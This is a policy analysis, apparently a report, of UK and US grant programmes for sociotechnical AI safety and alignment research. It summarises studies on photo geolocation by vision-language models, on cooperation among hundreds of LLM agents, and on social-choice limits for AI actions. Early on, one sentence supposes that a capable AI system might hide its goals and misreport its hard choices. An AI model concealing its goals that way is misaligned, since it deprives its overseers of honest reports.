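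Chang treats her project as alignment work. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that she named alignment as her focus in a February 2025 talk. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview for the student newspaper Cherwell, she predicted misalignment if developers stayed on their present course. AISI's summary of the awards also describes an effort to make AI choices "safer and more aligned". The project can count as systemic because a person takes part in the decision, but it should have been out of scope under the test AISI used for misinformation. AISI seems to have applied that test loosely, which benefited alignment.

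It is less clear how much the idea could contribute. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that Chang's earlier proposal, that machines should halt at hard choices and wait for a person, does not specify which kind of AI it concerns. A chatbot that discusses someone's career is very different from an algorithm that controls a car. The Oxford team partly answers this objection by working on particular uses. The paper also questions whether picking arbitrarily is always wrong in a hard choice. This doubt seems right for small decisions, since an assistant that stopped to ask about every restaurant would not be useful.

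The method is also difficult in practice because the system must distinguish a hard choice, which calls for a commitment, from an ordinary choice about which it knows too little, which calls for more information. The faculty described a one-year project using simplified models, and gave no figures for how often the models recognised hard choices correctly. The method also would not deal with a capable system that hid its goals, since such a system might not report its hard choices honestly.

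### Finding where a photograph was taken

The privacy project led by Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe and Michael Milford has a more concrete result, a study that all three co-wrote. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested how precisely 25 AI models could tell where a photo was taken. A stalker could use this ability to find a person's home or favourite café from a few posts.

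The researchers removed the location data from the image files and asked each model for a country, city, neighbourhood and exact position, with its reasons. They measured how far each model's coordinates were from the true ones. On a set of images chosen to resemble social media posts, the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, came within one kilometre for 61% of them. On two sets of varied photographs from Flickr, it did so for 23% and 19%. On street-level images from around the world, it came within 100 kilometres for only about 12%.

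The contrast matters because the models did best on the kind of picture people share. About 85% of the social-media-like images contained text, of the kind found on shopfronts, which probably helped. The 61% is therefore not the chance of locating any photograph of a person. The best model with downloadable weights reached 36%, so safeguards on commercial chatbots alone would leave a weaker version of the risk in place. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers expected precision to improve.

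Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy, brought a social scientist's perspective to the team. Grainge and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how people use and regulate the models, and that privacy limits the power of those who could carry out surveillance. But their experiment is a benchmark of model capability, a kind of test that Weidinger and colleagues had already found to be the most common, and computer scientists could have run it without Stilgoe. A study of the wider system might have examined whether a warning changes what people post, or how a platform could detect someone trying to locate a stranger. The benchmark justifies such studies and measures a risk that developers could reduce, but it offers little guidance on how to make a model follow people's intentions.

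### When hundreds of agents follow instructions

Du's group produced the result most directly relevant to alignment. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when many people send AI assistants to compete for the same resource. The paper acknowledges an EPSRC grant but does not name AISI's programme. The grant was probably part of that programme, because EPSRC administered its awards and the subject and lead researcher match.

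The researchers used three "social dilemmas", games in which each player does better by being selfish but everyone does worse if all of them are. In the public goods game, each player either keeps one point or contributes it to a common pot. The organisers double the pot and share it equally among all the players. With *n* players, of whom *c* contribute, the payoffs in each round are:

- contributor: 2*c*/*n*
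- free-rider: 2*c*/*n* + 1

If everyone contributes, each player receives two points, and if nobody does, each receives one. But a player in a group of *n* gets back only 2/*n* of a point from their own contribution, which is half a point in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The other games were about a disaster the group could prevent if at least half its members contributed, and a shared stock, such as a forest, that recovers only if enough players hold back.

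Willis and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to favour either its own interests or the group's, using words such as "selfish" and "altruistic". The model described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a computer program, which played 20 rounds. The 9,216 resulting programs ran without calling the model again, so the team could run games with up to 256 players. A developer could also read a strategy before anyone used it.

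The last experiment simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, selfish or collective. After a set of games, users compared their scores with those of randomly chosen peers and were more likely to copy a peer who had done better. A few switched at random. The team repeated this for 2,000 generations and ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size. The table gives the average over the final 100 generations. Welfare is the total score on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

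| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In large groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. The rules partly explain this, at least in the public goods game, where contributors get much less back from their own contributions in a group of 64. But the results also depended on the model. When all the agents in a public goods game were selfish versions of the same model, Gemini agents maintained good welfare, while GPT agents did almost as badly as possible. The Gemini agents may have followed the selfish instruction less fully, or they may have served their users better, because even a selfish player in a repeated game can gain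 from cooperating while others do.

The result matters for alignment because agents that carried out their users' instructions well did not necessarily produce a good outcome for the group. An assistant that competes hard for its user may be doing what the user intended. The finding gives some experimental support to the argument that AI systems aligned in this narrow sense could still harm people. Willis and colleagues suggest two kinds of remedy. Developers could train models to give weight to the common good, and the designers of the wider system could introduce reputations, communication or limits on what agents may do. The first is close to alignment research, and economists and political scientists have studied the second for decades.

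The agents in this artificial setting had only two possible actions, could not communicate, and did not know who had done what, so they could not build the reputations that people often rely on to keep cooperation going. All three models were small and ran with little reasoning effort to save money. The results varied with how strongly users favoured successful peers, though larger groups remained riskier. The study identifies a danger worth testing for but does not show how likely it is in a real market.

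Du had also begun this line of research before the grant. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (January 2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked language models to write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game of the same general kind, and simulated how populations using those strategies would evolve. The later work extended this from pairs to large groups. AISI's money probably helped, but the group might have done this work anyway. The project used methods from game theory, which economists and biologists developed, though none of its leads was an economist.

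### The second phase

Most of the twenty projects, including Macrae's work on incidents, Neff's on unions and the confidential inference project at Imperial, have no public findings that can be traced to the grant. AISI has not published an overall account of their results. Research often appears a year or more after a grant ends, and a monitoring guide for union representatives may never become a journal article. But people outside the programme cannot yet tell whether these projects made a workplace, hospital or computer network safer.

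AISI had intended the seed grants to lead to larger grants in a second phase, and told applicants that a main measure of success would be whether the first phase identified promising directions for these. UKRI told prospective reviewers to expect "future rounds with more substantial awards", and the government said the rest of the £8.5 million would become available as further phases opened.

No second phase has been officially announced. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute's grants page said that the application window had closed and the 20 projects were under way, but it did not mention another round.

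AISI opened a separate Challenge Fund in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for AI safety and security research. Its topics included failures of AI in finance, healthcare and energy, so a team from the systemic programme could have applied. But these grants were no larger than the systemic programme's first grants, and AISI did not describe the fund as the promised second phase. About £4.5 million of the £8.5 million announced in Seoul has therefore not been publicly linked to any award under the systemic programme.

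## Responsible AI UK and whether disciplines worked together

AISI let applicants for its systemic grants choose their own partners, whereas Responsible AI UK (RAI UK) required a mix of disciplines for its largest grants. RAI UK's reason was the principle of responsible innovation, which is older than the field of AI safety. Under this principle, people who develop a technology with public money should consider its effects on society from the start, while they can still change the design. A lawyer or sociologist may therefore belong on the team before anyone has identified a danger, because part of the team's work is to look for dangers.

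Someone can be on a research team without influencing its work. A lawyer, for example, might change what the engineers build or might only write the ethics section of the application. Earlier attempts to include social research in large scientific programmes had run into this problem.

### From the genome project to UK research policy

The best-known attempt was part of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. When the project began in 1990, its US funders set aside about 3% of their budgets, and later 5%, for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. Scholars used the money to study questions such as whether insurers might turn away people who carried a gene that raised their risk of disease.

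Critics objected that this research had little influence on the science, because the laboratories kept sequencing regardless of what the ethicists found and the ethicists had no say in how they did it. Supporters could reply that the work had mattered outside the laboratory. In 2008 the United States banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds, after years of debate to which these scholars had contributed. Both sides can be right, since the programme may have helped society prepare for genetics while having little effect on the science itself.

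UK research councils later tried to bring social scientists closer to the decisions. In 2011 a team of engineers and climate scientists wanted to pump water up a one-kilometre hose to a balloon. The trial was harmless, but the equipment might one day have sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The councils sent the plan to a panel that included social scientists, and the panel asked the team to do more work on its wider implications and on public opinion. The trial was postponed, and in 2012 the team called it off, partly because of a dispute over a related patent application.

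Jack Stilgoe, who later co-led the systemic grant on finding where photographs were taken, helped develop a framework for responsible innovation based on this case. EPSRC, the engineering research council, adopted a version of it in 2013. Under the framework, researchers should anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on their own assumptions, engage with other people, and act on what they learn. The last step addresses the complaint about the genome project, because a study of social effects that leads to no action does not satisfy the framework.

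RAI UK made the framework compulsory in *Keystone Projects* (2023), the call for its largest grants. It would not fund teams that applied responsible innovation only to how they ran their research and not to their research topic. The US National Science Foundation gave a similar rationale for its ReDDDoT programme.

The framework could turn into paperwork, because any competent applicant can write a paragraph about anticipated effects and then carry on as before. RAI UK's assessment rules did little to prevent this. Reviewers treated the quality of the research and its fit with RAI UK's vision as primary criteria, while plans for responsible innovation and the balance of skills on the team were secondary. A mix of disciplines made a team eligible, but its plan for working together counted for less than the quality of its research idea.

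### What RAI UK funded

By January 2026 RAI UK described itself as a £35 million investment, almost certainly the original £31 million plus the £4 million that UKRI added later. It had put more than £17 million of this into projects.

The largest grants went to "keystone" projects. RAI UK offered up to £10 million for three to five of them, at £2 million to £3.5 million each, and eventually awarded about £10.5 million to three. It therefore funded the smallest number of projects it had planned for, at close to the maximum size. The thirteen fields in the call were:

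- computer science and engineering
- medicine and health studies
- law, politics, psychology and sociology
- applied ethics, philosophy and the humanities
- management science, organisational management and innovation studies

Researchers in the first two fields are the most likely to build AI systems, so most of the list covered people who study or use the technology. RAI UK said it would also consider other disciplines.

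RAI UK's rules encouraged collaboration beyond a single team. Each project had to keep 20% of its money and researchers' time for joint activities that RAI UK and other AI programmes would define later, and it needed an advisory board with an independent chair. But the timetable favoured researchers who already knew each other. RAI UK published the full call on 30 November 2023 and wanted expressions of interest by 15 December, which left applicants about two weeks to find partners in other disciplines and agree on a research question.

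The other grants were much smaller. Two "satellite" projects received £750,000 and £650,000, one to bring public views into AI research and the other to study how responsible AI might raise productivity. RAI UK also funded international partnerships, projects led by its own postdoctoral researchers, and "impact accelerators" that put existing research into use. The eleven collaboration grants of January 2026 averaged about £18,000, which can start a collaboration but will not pay for years of joint work. Researchers at Warwick and two NHS trusts are using one of these grants to evaluate software that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes.

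### Uncertainty in the police station and the courtroom

PROBabLE Futures, a keystone project that received nearly £3.5 million, studies AI in law enforcement. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, leads the project. She told UKRI that the main problem is that AI tools take information from one part of the system and affect people's lives in another. She expects a miscarriage of justice sooner or later.

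An invented example shows how this could happen. Police scan 50,000 faces at a football ground, looking for ten wanted people who are in the crowd. The software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent person in every thousand. That makes about 59 matches, nine of them correct, so a match has about a 15% chance of being right. An officer who knows this will treat a match as a reason to check someone's identity.

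Now suppose that the match is also entered in a database as a sighting near a crime. A second tool uses the database to estimate how likely people are to offend, and a magistrate sees its score when deciding on bail. The 15% no longer appears by this stage, so the magistrate sees a high score for someone who went to a football game. This can happen even if neither supplier has lied about its product and both tools have passed their own tests, because the second tool was tested on accurate records.

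Oswald's team set out to develop a framework to help police and courts understand such uncertainty as it passes between systems. Statisticians can calculate how errors accumulate, but how much doubt a court should tolerate before it refuses bail is a question for lawyers, who need to know whether the software can report a probability at all. Legal research would have changed the technology if the lawyers' answer led a developer to replace the word "match" with a probability.

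The project's early work reached policymakers in 2025, when Oswald and two colleagues submitted evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI, according to RAI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The call allows keystone projects to continue until early 2028, so the framework may still change a good deal. The submission shows that the team has views on regulation, but a much better sign that the framework worked would be a police force buying, rejecting or redesigning a tool because of it.

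### Integration and the service role

*Logics of Interdisciplinarity* (2008), by Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys, describes three ways disciplines combine, drawing on studies of fields such as environmental research and the computer industry. Sometimes disciplines work together on fairly equal terms to produce a synthesis. In other cases, one discipline serves another by filling a gap the other has defined. Researchers from one discipline also sometimes set out to challenge the assumptions of another, which can be productive even when it is uncomfortable.

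The most important question for AI safety grants is whether the technical work changed. A project integrates disciplines when one changes another's questions or methods, through cooperation or argument. Social scientists have a service role when they handle ethics, outreach or public acceptance without affecting the technical work.

A sociologist might join a team that is building a hospital chatbot. If she runs a workshop to explain the finished chatbot to patients, she has a service role. If she finds that patients stop reading after the first sentence, and the engineers start testing whether warnings appear there, her work has been integrated. A useful test is whether the engineers would have built the same chatbot without her, as they would have in the first case.

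The service role can still be worthwhile, since patients may well need the workshop. But a funder that pays for social science in order to make AI safer should want to know which of the two it is getting. RAI UK's public descriptions give some indication:

| Project | Stated aim | What would show integration |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (Glasgow) | Tools that let people without a background in AI take part in audits | Participants identify a kind of harm that the developers had not planned to measure |
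| AdSoLve (Queen Mary University of London) | Address the limitations of language models in medicine and law | Doctors or lawyers change which errors the researchers test for or try to prevent |
| Public Voices in AI (Digital Good Network, Alan Turing Institute, Ada Lovelace Institute) | Make sure that AI research, development and policy take account of public views | A developer changes a system because of what the public said |

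The Glasgow project has the most promising design. Its leader, Simone Stumpf, wants to give the power to audit AI to the people who best understand its likely effects. For example, a nurse might notice that a model's summaries leave out whether a patient lives alone. That matters for sending the patient home safely, but a standard accuracy test would miss it. Integration between disciplines would still depend on whether the tools let the nurse add that concern or only let her score the model on a list computer scientists had already written.

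Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, leads AdSoLve, so a computer scientist is in charge of a project about other professions' problems. That could leave the doctors and lawyers in a supporting role, perhaps marking the answers of models the technical team has chosen. But it also means that the project's leader can change the methods in response to what they say.

Public Voices in AI is the most likely of the three to end up in a service role, because its main task was to gather and share knowledge about what people think. Helen Kennedy, who led it, wanted public views to inform development as well as policy, but developers outside the project would have to act on them. A project could also increase public trust in AI, as UKRI wanted, without changing any AI system.

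### What RAI UK reported, and how much of it was alignment

RAI UK's annual report lists what its researchers had recorded by August 2025, including 157 publications, 103 collaborations, 432 engagement activities, 36 influences on policy, and 14 artistic and technical products. These figures are self-reported and the report is partly promotional, so it cannot replace an independent evaluation. Its figures for further funding also differ, with £1.9 million in the table of results and an estimate of at least £3 million in the introduction.

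RAI UK's researchers listed about thirty engagement activities for every artistic or technical product, as one would expect from a programme that mainly produces advice, training and networks. This ratio does not prove that social scientists had a service role, because a publication could describe a new method that two disciplines developed together. To find out what role they had, an evaluator would need to compare the original plans with the finished systems and ask the engineers what changed and why.

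Little of the portfolio concerns alignment. RAI UK groups its projects under seven headings, from the creative industries to transport, and none of those headings is about controlling advanced AI. The projects range from responsible AI in music to software for processing bananas. RAI UK did contribute to the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 experts reviewed the risks of advanced AI, but its chief executive, Gopal Ramchurn, focused on sustainability as a senior adviser to the report.

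Among the large projects, AdSoLve comes closest to alignment work, because a model that gives false medical or legal answers is not doing what its users intend. If its whole grant counted as alignment, the alignment share would be about a fifth of the £17 million. If the definition covered only work relevant to systems more capable than their overseers, the project titles suggest the share would be near zero. Titles are a rough guide, and some projects may have produced methods that alignment researchers can use. But the portfolio is roughly what RAI UK asked for. In the keystone call, it noted that the government had recently drawn attention to longer-term safety issues and said that "short to medium term risks remain outstanding".

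### Social scientists inside a mathematical programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency that funds high-risk research, brought social scientists into a programme much closer to alignment. The £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began as an attempt to give mathematical guarantees about what AI systems would do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £3.4 million to teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences. That is about 6% of the programme's budget, only slightly more than the share the genome project's funders had spent on ethics. ARIA planned to spend another £1 million later on studying the technology's effects on society.

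The original design shows why mathematicians might need these teams. Suppose an AI system is going to manage an electricity grid:

1. Experts build a mathematical model of the grid.
2. People specify what counts as safe, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.
3. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid, with a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A separate program checks the proof before the plan goes ahead.

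The proof guarantees only what people specified in the second step. An engineer can calculate that one plan saves £50 million a year and makes a winter blackout slightly more likely, but cannot calculate whether the saving is worth the risk or whose homes should lose power first. ARIA wanted tools for making such decisions. One possibility was to adapt the "societal risk curves" that regulators use for nuclear power, which plot how often an accident may happen against how many people it would kill. A society might tolerate fairly frequent accidents that each kill one person but insist that accidents killing thousands be extremely rare.

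This is a better argument for including social science in an alignment budget than the general claim that AI affects society. Alignment aims to make systems do what people intend, and people intend different things for the grid. ARIA also set a demanding standard by judging the projects on whether they shaped the design and use of Safeguarded AI systems. It wanted outputs that the technical teams could use directly, including algorithms and mathematical theories.

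ARIA chose six teams, which work on AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, the governance of AI laboratories, ways to verify safety without revealing private information, methods for combining people's safety preferences, and public deliberation about specifications. The privacy project, at the University of Birmingham and a German cybersecurity centre, seems to be mostly computer science, which suggests that ARIA defined a sociotechnical team broadly.

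#### Deciding what an AI system may do

The project on combining preferences has produced the clearest example of disciplines sharing a method. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) is about which options a society should permit when its members disagree. It uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, which economists and political theorists helped create. The paper's method could apply to laws, medical treatments, or the actions an AI system may take without human approval.

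The simplest rule is a threshold, which permits an option if enough people accept it, such as half. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently while also treating people equally, treating identical options alike, and never rejecting an option because more people accept it. But a threshold can badly fail a minority. Suppose 100 people consider 20 actions an AI system might take during a power shortage, one of which is to cut power to a particular district first. The 75 people who live elsewhere accept it and the 25 who live there do not, so it passes.

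Dong and colleagues therefore give groups a limited veto. In a population of *n* people, a group of *s* people can block an option if all of them find it unacceptable and

- the share of options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 − *s*/*n*.

For the 25 residents, that share must be greater than 75%, so they can block the plan to cut off their district if they all prefer at least 16 of the 20 actions to it. A group of five cannot block any action. Even if all five preferred the other 19, that would be exactly 95% of the 20, and the rule requires more. A larger group can block more actions, but only those its members agree they like least.

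The researchers prefer a version in which an option becomes harder to block as more people accept it. They also rule out options that are clearly inferior to others. In tests on five datasets, covering elections, ethical judgments about AI and moral decisions, rules that could violate one of the principles in theory did violate it in the data.

Here an idea from the study of voting has become a formula that a programmer could use to set limits on an AI system. It is less certain that the formula will affect a real system. The datasets contain people's opinions about elections and moral dilemmas, so the experiments did not involve a specification for a working grid or any other Safeguarded AI system. Someone also has to choose the 20 actions, and because the veto depends on the share of options that people prefer, that person could weaken or strengthen a minority by adding or removing bad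 options.

Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, who lead the ARIA project on models of society, have questioned whether preferences are the right starting point. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference ranking records what people choose but not why. Someone who scrolls through social media for three hours may value the company of friends or may be unable to stop, and a system that learns only from behaviour cannot tell the difference. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use more structured descriptions of what people care about, based on work in philosophy.

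One method they describe starts with interviews about what people would pay attention to in a difficult situation. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser, and an algorithm combines the judgments to find the values that the group considers wisest. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and its result were fair. That is encouraging about legitimacy, but a process that people consider fair may not make a model behave well. Edelman and colleagues accept that such approaches are still mostly theoretical, and warn that "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that gives developers little guidance, which is a fair criticism of much of the field.

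#### When the technical plan changed

ARIA's programme changed direction while the six teams were at work. ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning part of the system, but cancelled that part after AI advanced faster than it had expected. Ammann, the programme's director, explains in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the money went instead to tools that help AI agents write and check mathematical proofs. The first applications would be in cybersecurity.

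ARIA left the social scientists' contracts unchanged when it revised its plans, and Ammann's thesis still includes their work among the programme's main questions. It is encouraging that ARIA did not treat them as an optional extra. But the revision removed one intended user of their work, the new non-profit. ARIA had suggested that the researchers could test its governance and write decision-making rules for its bylaws. Other AI laboratories could adopt such rules, though ARIA has much less influence over them. Working closely with a technical project gives social scientists a better chance of shaping it, but they also lose more if it is cancelled.

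### How mixed proposals fare

RAI UK's requirement and ARIA's separate call both protected social scientists from competing directly with purely technical teams. Whether they needed this protection depends on how well mixed proposals do in an open competition.

The largest study of this question suggests that interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to an Australian basic research programme between 2010 and 2014, including the rejected ones. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. The researchers scored each proposal from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mix of very distant fields. A project that combined biology and art would score higher than one that combined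 biochemistry and genetics.

The chance of success fell steadily as the score rose. The researchers' fitted model implies a success rate of about 20.5% for proposals in a single field and 14.7% for the most mixed. The pattern remained after they accounted for the main research field and the type of university, and it appeared in most disciplines.

Bromham and colleagues could not tell why proposals that mixed disciplines were funded less often. Reviewers may be biased against work partly outside their own field, or mixed proposals may be less focused and weaker on average. Reserving money for mixed teams would correct for reviewer bias, but it would reward weak proposals if quality is the problem.

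Later research suggests that how interdisciplinary proposals fare may depend on how they are reviewed. In *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals in project evaluation*, Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022) studied COST, a European organisation that funds research networks, and found that mixing disciplines made no difference to a proposal's score. In their summary for Information Matters, *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* (2022), they suggest this may be because COST did not use panels to evaluate proposals. But COST also differs from the Australian programme in what it funds. Reviewers may be more willing to accept a mix of disciplines in a network, whose purpose is to bring people together, than in a laboratory project.

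Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, observed panel meetings and interviewed panel members at a wide variety of funders. She found that individual reviewers tended to judge only part of a proposal and to favour approaches like their own. This fits the Australian result, though her study was exploratory and was not designed to measure how many proposals lose funding because of these tendencies.

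Researchers who cross disciplines may do better over a whole career. In *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) examined 44,419 grants from the UK research councils between 2006 and 2018. They matched researchers funded by at least two councils with similar researchers funded by only one. In 958 matched pairs, the two groups published about the same number of papers, but those with more than one funder received fewer citations. In a second comparison, of 709 pairs, the researchers with more than one funder went on to win more grants and more money.

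That result does not contradict the Australian one. Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals, so the successful researchers may have applied more often. Their measure is also weak evidence about teams of engineers and sociologists, because in the early years researchers with several funders most often combined biology with medicine or with engineering and physical sciences. Biochemistry is much closer to medicine than robotics is to the philosophy of law.

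None of these studies examined AI safety grants, and all of them measured money, scores or citations rather than how well disciplines were integrated. They still give funders a reason to be careful with open calls, where a panel that judges mixed teams alongside specialists may reject good collaborations because no single reviewer understands the whole proposal. The systemic grants were an open call of this kind, and AISI could use its application records to check whether mixed teams were at a disadvantage.

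## The US National Science Foundation's responsible technology programme

RAI UK and ARIA chose to include social scientists, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF) did so partly to comply with a law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidising semiconductor factories, also gave duties to NSF's new Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which helps turn research into products.

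### What Congress required

Section 10398, a single sentence in the U.S. Code, requires NSF's director to engage "experts in the social dimensions of science and technology" and set up formal ways for the public to comment, so that TIP takes ethical, legal and societal considerations into account. The duty applies to TIP's choice of technologies, its grant decisions, and every stage of the projects it supports.

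Taken literally, that requires more than one grant programme. A lawyer on a responsible technology project has no say in a separate TIP project on quantum computing, so NSF might have come closer to the law's aim by putting such experts on all of TIP's review panels. But Congress qualified both duties with the words "as appropriate", which lets the director decide which experts to involve and how much to consult the public. Congress also set no minimum spending in this provision, whereas the genome project's funders had reserved a share of their budgets for ethics. The sentence does not mention AI safety or any particular discipline.

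Congress had tried something similar in 2010, when it redefined the "broader impacts" criterion that NSF reviewers used to judge each proposal's effects on society. It did so after general disappointment with the criterion, according to *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"* in Issues in Science and Technology. Applicants can often satisfy the criterion with school visits or a training scheme, without having to change their research. Section 10398 was more ambitious because it brought outside experts into TIP's decisions. Section 10343 of the same Act deals separately with research ethics. *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act* (Seger, 2024) reports that NSF asked for advice on that section in August 2024, including on how reviewers could take account of ethical, social, safety and security concerns.

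A mandate of this kind can keep an agency spending on social science after the officials who favoured it have left. But the mandate is not evidence that the spending makes technology safer, and NSF still had to rely on the argument for responsible innovation to support that claim.

### How NSF wrote the call

NSF cited section 10398 in its January 2024 call for ReDDDoT, its responsible technology programme. Six NSF directorates took part, including those for computing, biology and the social sciences. NSF wanted teams to combine fields such as computing, sociology, public policy, geosciences, engineering, biological sciences, economics, ethics and law.

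Five philanthropic funders promised annual contributions: Pivotal Ventures, the Siegel Family Endowment, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's innovation fund, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Ford Foundation. They took no part in the merit review, but NSF could show them proposals and anonymous copies of the reviews.

The criterion on team composition applied to every proposal, from a $75,000 workshop to a $1.5 million project. Reviewers had to consider whether the team's expertise suited its goals, which is more flexible than requiring particular disciplines. A team designing flood warnings might need a hydrologist and a local emergency planner but have little need for a philosopher. But reviewers must notice who is missing, and a panel of engineers might not realise that a project needs a lawyer. For the largest grants, NSF also wanted a plan of up to three pages explaining how the partners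 would work together and sustain the collaboration.

Most applicants had to work on AI, biotechnology or disaster prevention. Workshops could cover any of the ten technologies listed in another section of the Act, such as robotics or advanced materials. NSF named eleven values that might guide a project, including safety, equity, sustainability and privacy. Alignment researchers could have applied, but nothing in the call was aimed at them.

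### The 44 awards

NSF had expected to make 28 to 36 awards for $16 million, but made 44 for more than $18 million. The last column of this table counts joint awards with the same title as one project.

| Type of grant | Maximum size | Awards planned | Awards made | Separate projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning grant | $300,000 | 10–12 | 21 | 20 |
| Research coordination network | $500,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
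| Workshop | $75,000 | 8–10 | 9 | 9 |
| Three-year project | $1.5 million | 8–12 | 14 | 8 |

The biggest departure from the plan was in planning grants, which NSF nearly doubled. These grants were meant to help teams find partners, run pilot studies and prepare a larger proposal for a later round, so much of their value depended on NSF holding that round.

The titles in NSF's award list give a rough idea of how much of the programme concerned AI. Twenty-four of the 44 titles mention it, covering 20 of the 37 separate projects. Two more projects, on language technologies and on the integrity of digital content, probably involve it too. If every project received the maximum grant and joint projects shared a single budget, the 20 projects would have cost about $8.5 million, and all 22 about $11.5 million.

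None of the titles mentions alignment. The closest may be a planning grant at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for work on speech AI with communities of people who stutter. Speech software trained mostly on fluent speakers can interrupt during a pause or turn a repeated syllable into extra words. A phone asked to "call my sister" might call a colleague instead. This is an alignment problem in the loose sense that the software fails to do what its user intended. The likely remedies are training on more varied recordings and a longer wait before the software responds, neither of which would help people control a system more capable than themselves.

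The project could still integrate disciplines well. Some people who stutter may want a transcript that leaves out their repetitions, while others may object to software that tidies up their speech. An engineer cannot settle this by improving the accuracy score, because the two groups disagree about what counts as accurate.

A workshop at Texas A&M University on AI and biosecurity was closer to the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers. A model that helps someone design a pathogen may be doing exactly what its user wants, in which case making it more obedient to users would increase the danger. Biologists and policy experts could suggest other defences, such as screening orders for DNA. This is plainly AI safety work, but workshops received at most $75,000, or about 0.4% of the programme's money, enough for a meeting and perhaps a research agenda.

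ReDDDoT probably funded almost no alignment research, if alignment is defined strictly. NSF had not intended the programme to fund such work, and had recently opened another programme for technical safety research.

### A narrower call for safe machine learning

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) came from the computing directorate alone. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a long-standing interest in risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. NSF sought systems that researchers could show to be safe with high confidence, not just accurate on average. Applicants had to deal with extreme events and find ways to detect unsafe behaviour.

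NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. According to ExecutiveGov, one was based on "distributional" reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns which actions earn the most on average. An invented delivery robot shows why an average can be dangerous. The robot has two routes:

- The slow route earns 10 points on every trip.
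- The fast route earns 12 points on 999 trips out of 1,000. On the remaining trip the robot hits someone and loses 1,000 points.

The fast route averages (999 × 12 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000, or about 11 points, so a robot that learns only averages will choose it. A distributional method learns how likely each possible outcome is, so the robot's designers can rule out any route with, say, more than a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, however good its average. Another project used a specification to guide a system's learning.

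This work is much closer to alignment than most of ReDDDoT. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme under "potential risks from advanced AI". The methods are easiest to apply where people can state precisely what safety means, as with a robot that must keep its distance from pedestrians. Specifying good medical advice is harder, and specifying an honest answer from a system that has more information than the person asking is harder still. Counting the whole $10.9 million as alignment funding would therefore be generous.

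Someone also has to decide whether one collision in a million trips is acceptable. The computing directorate's call left this question to the engineers or their customers. ARIA had treated it as a reason to bring in social scientists. NSF could have paired some of the 11 technical teams with people from its social science directorate, at little extra cost, instead of keeping the two kinds of research in separate programmes.

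The two programmes spent similar amounts on AI, but their results are hard to compare. The technical projects were only starting when NSF announced their awards, and ReDDDoT's three-year projects were due to run until about 2027. NSF normally requires grant holders to publish a short account of the outcomes when a grant ends, which should eventually make a comparison possible.

The technical programme had two application deadlines, the second in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. This does not show that anyone cancelled the programme for political reasons, since it may have run its course.

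### A second call and 1,752 terminated grants

NSF had said it expected to hold another ReDDDoT round, and it opened one in April 2025, under a new administration. The new round kept the same three technologies and the aim of building ethical, legal and societal considerations into their design, but some of the language changed. In 2024 NSF had wanted to empower communities "including economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations". The University of Utah's notice of the new call, *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)*, refers instead to "all Americans", and to "broad" rather than "inclusive" communities of interest.

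Applications were due by 8 July 2025. It is unclear whether NSF made awards under this call or withdrew it. If it made none, the teams with planning grants lost the funding opportunity they had been preparing for.

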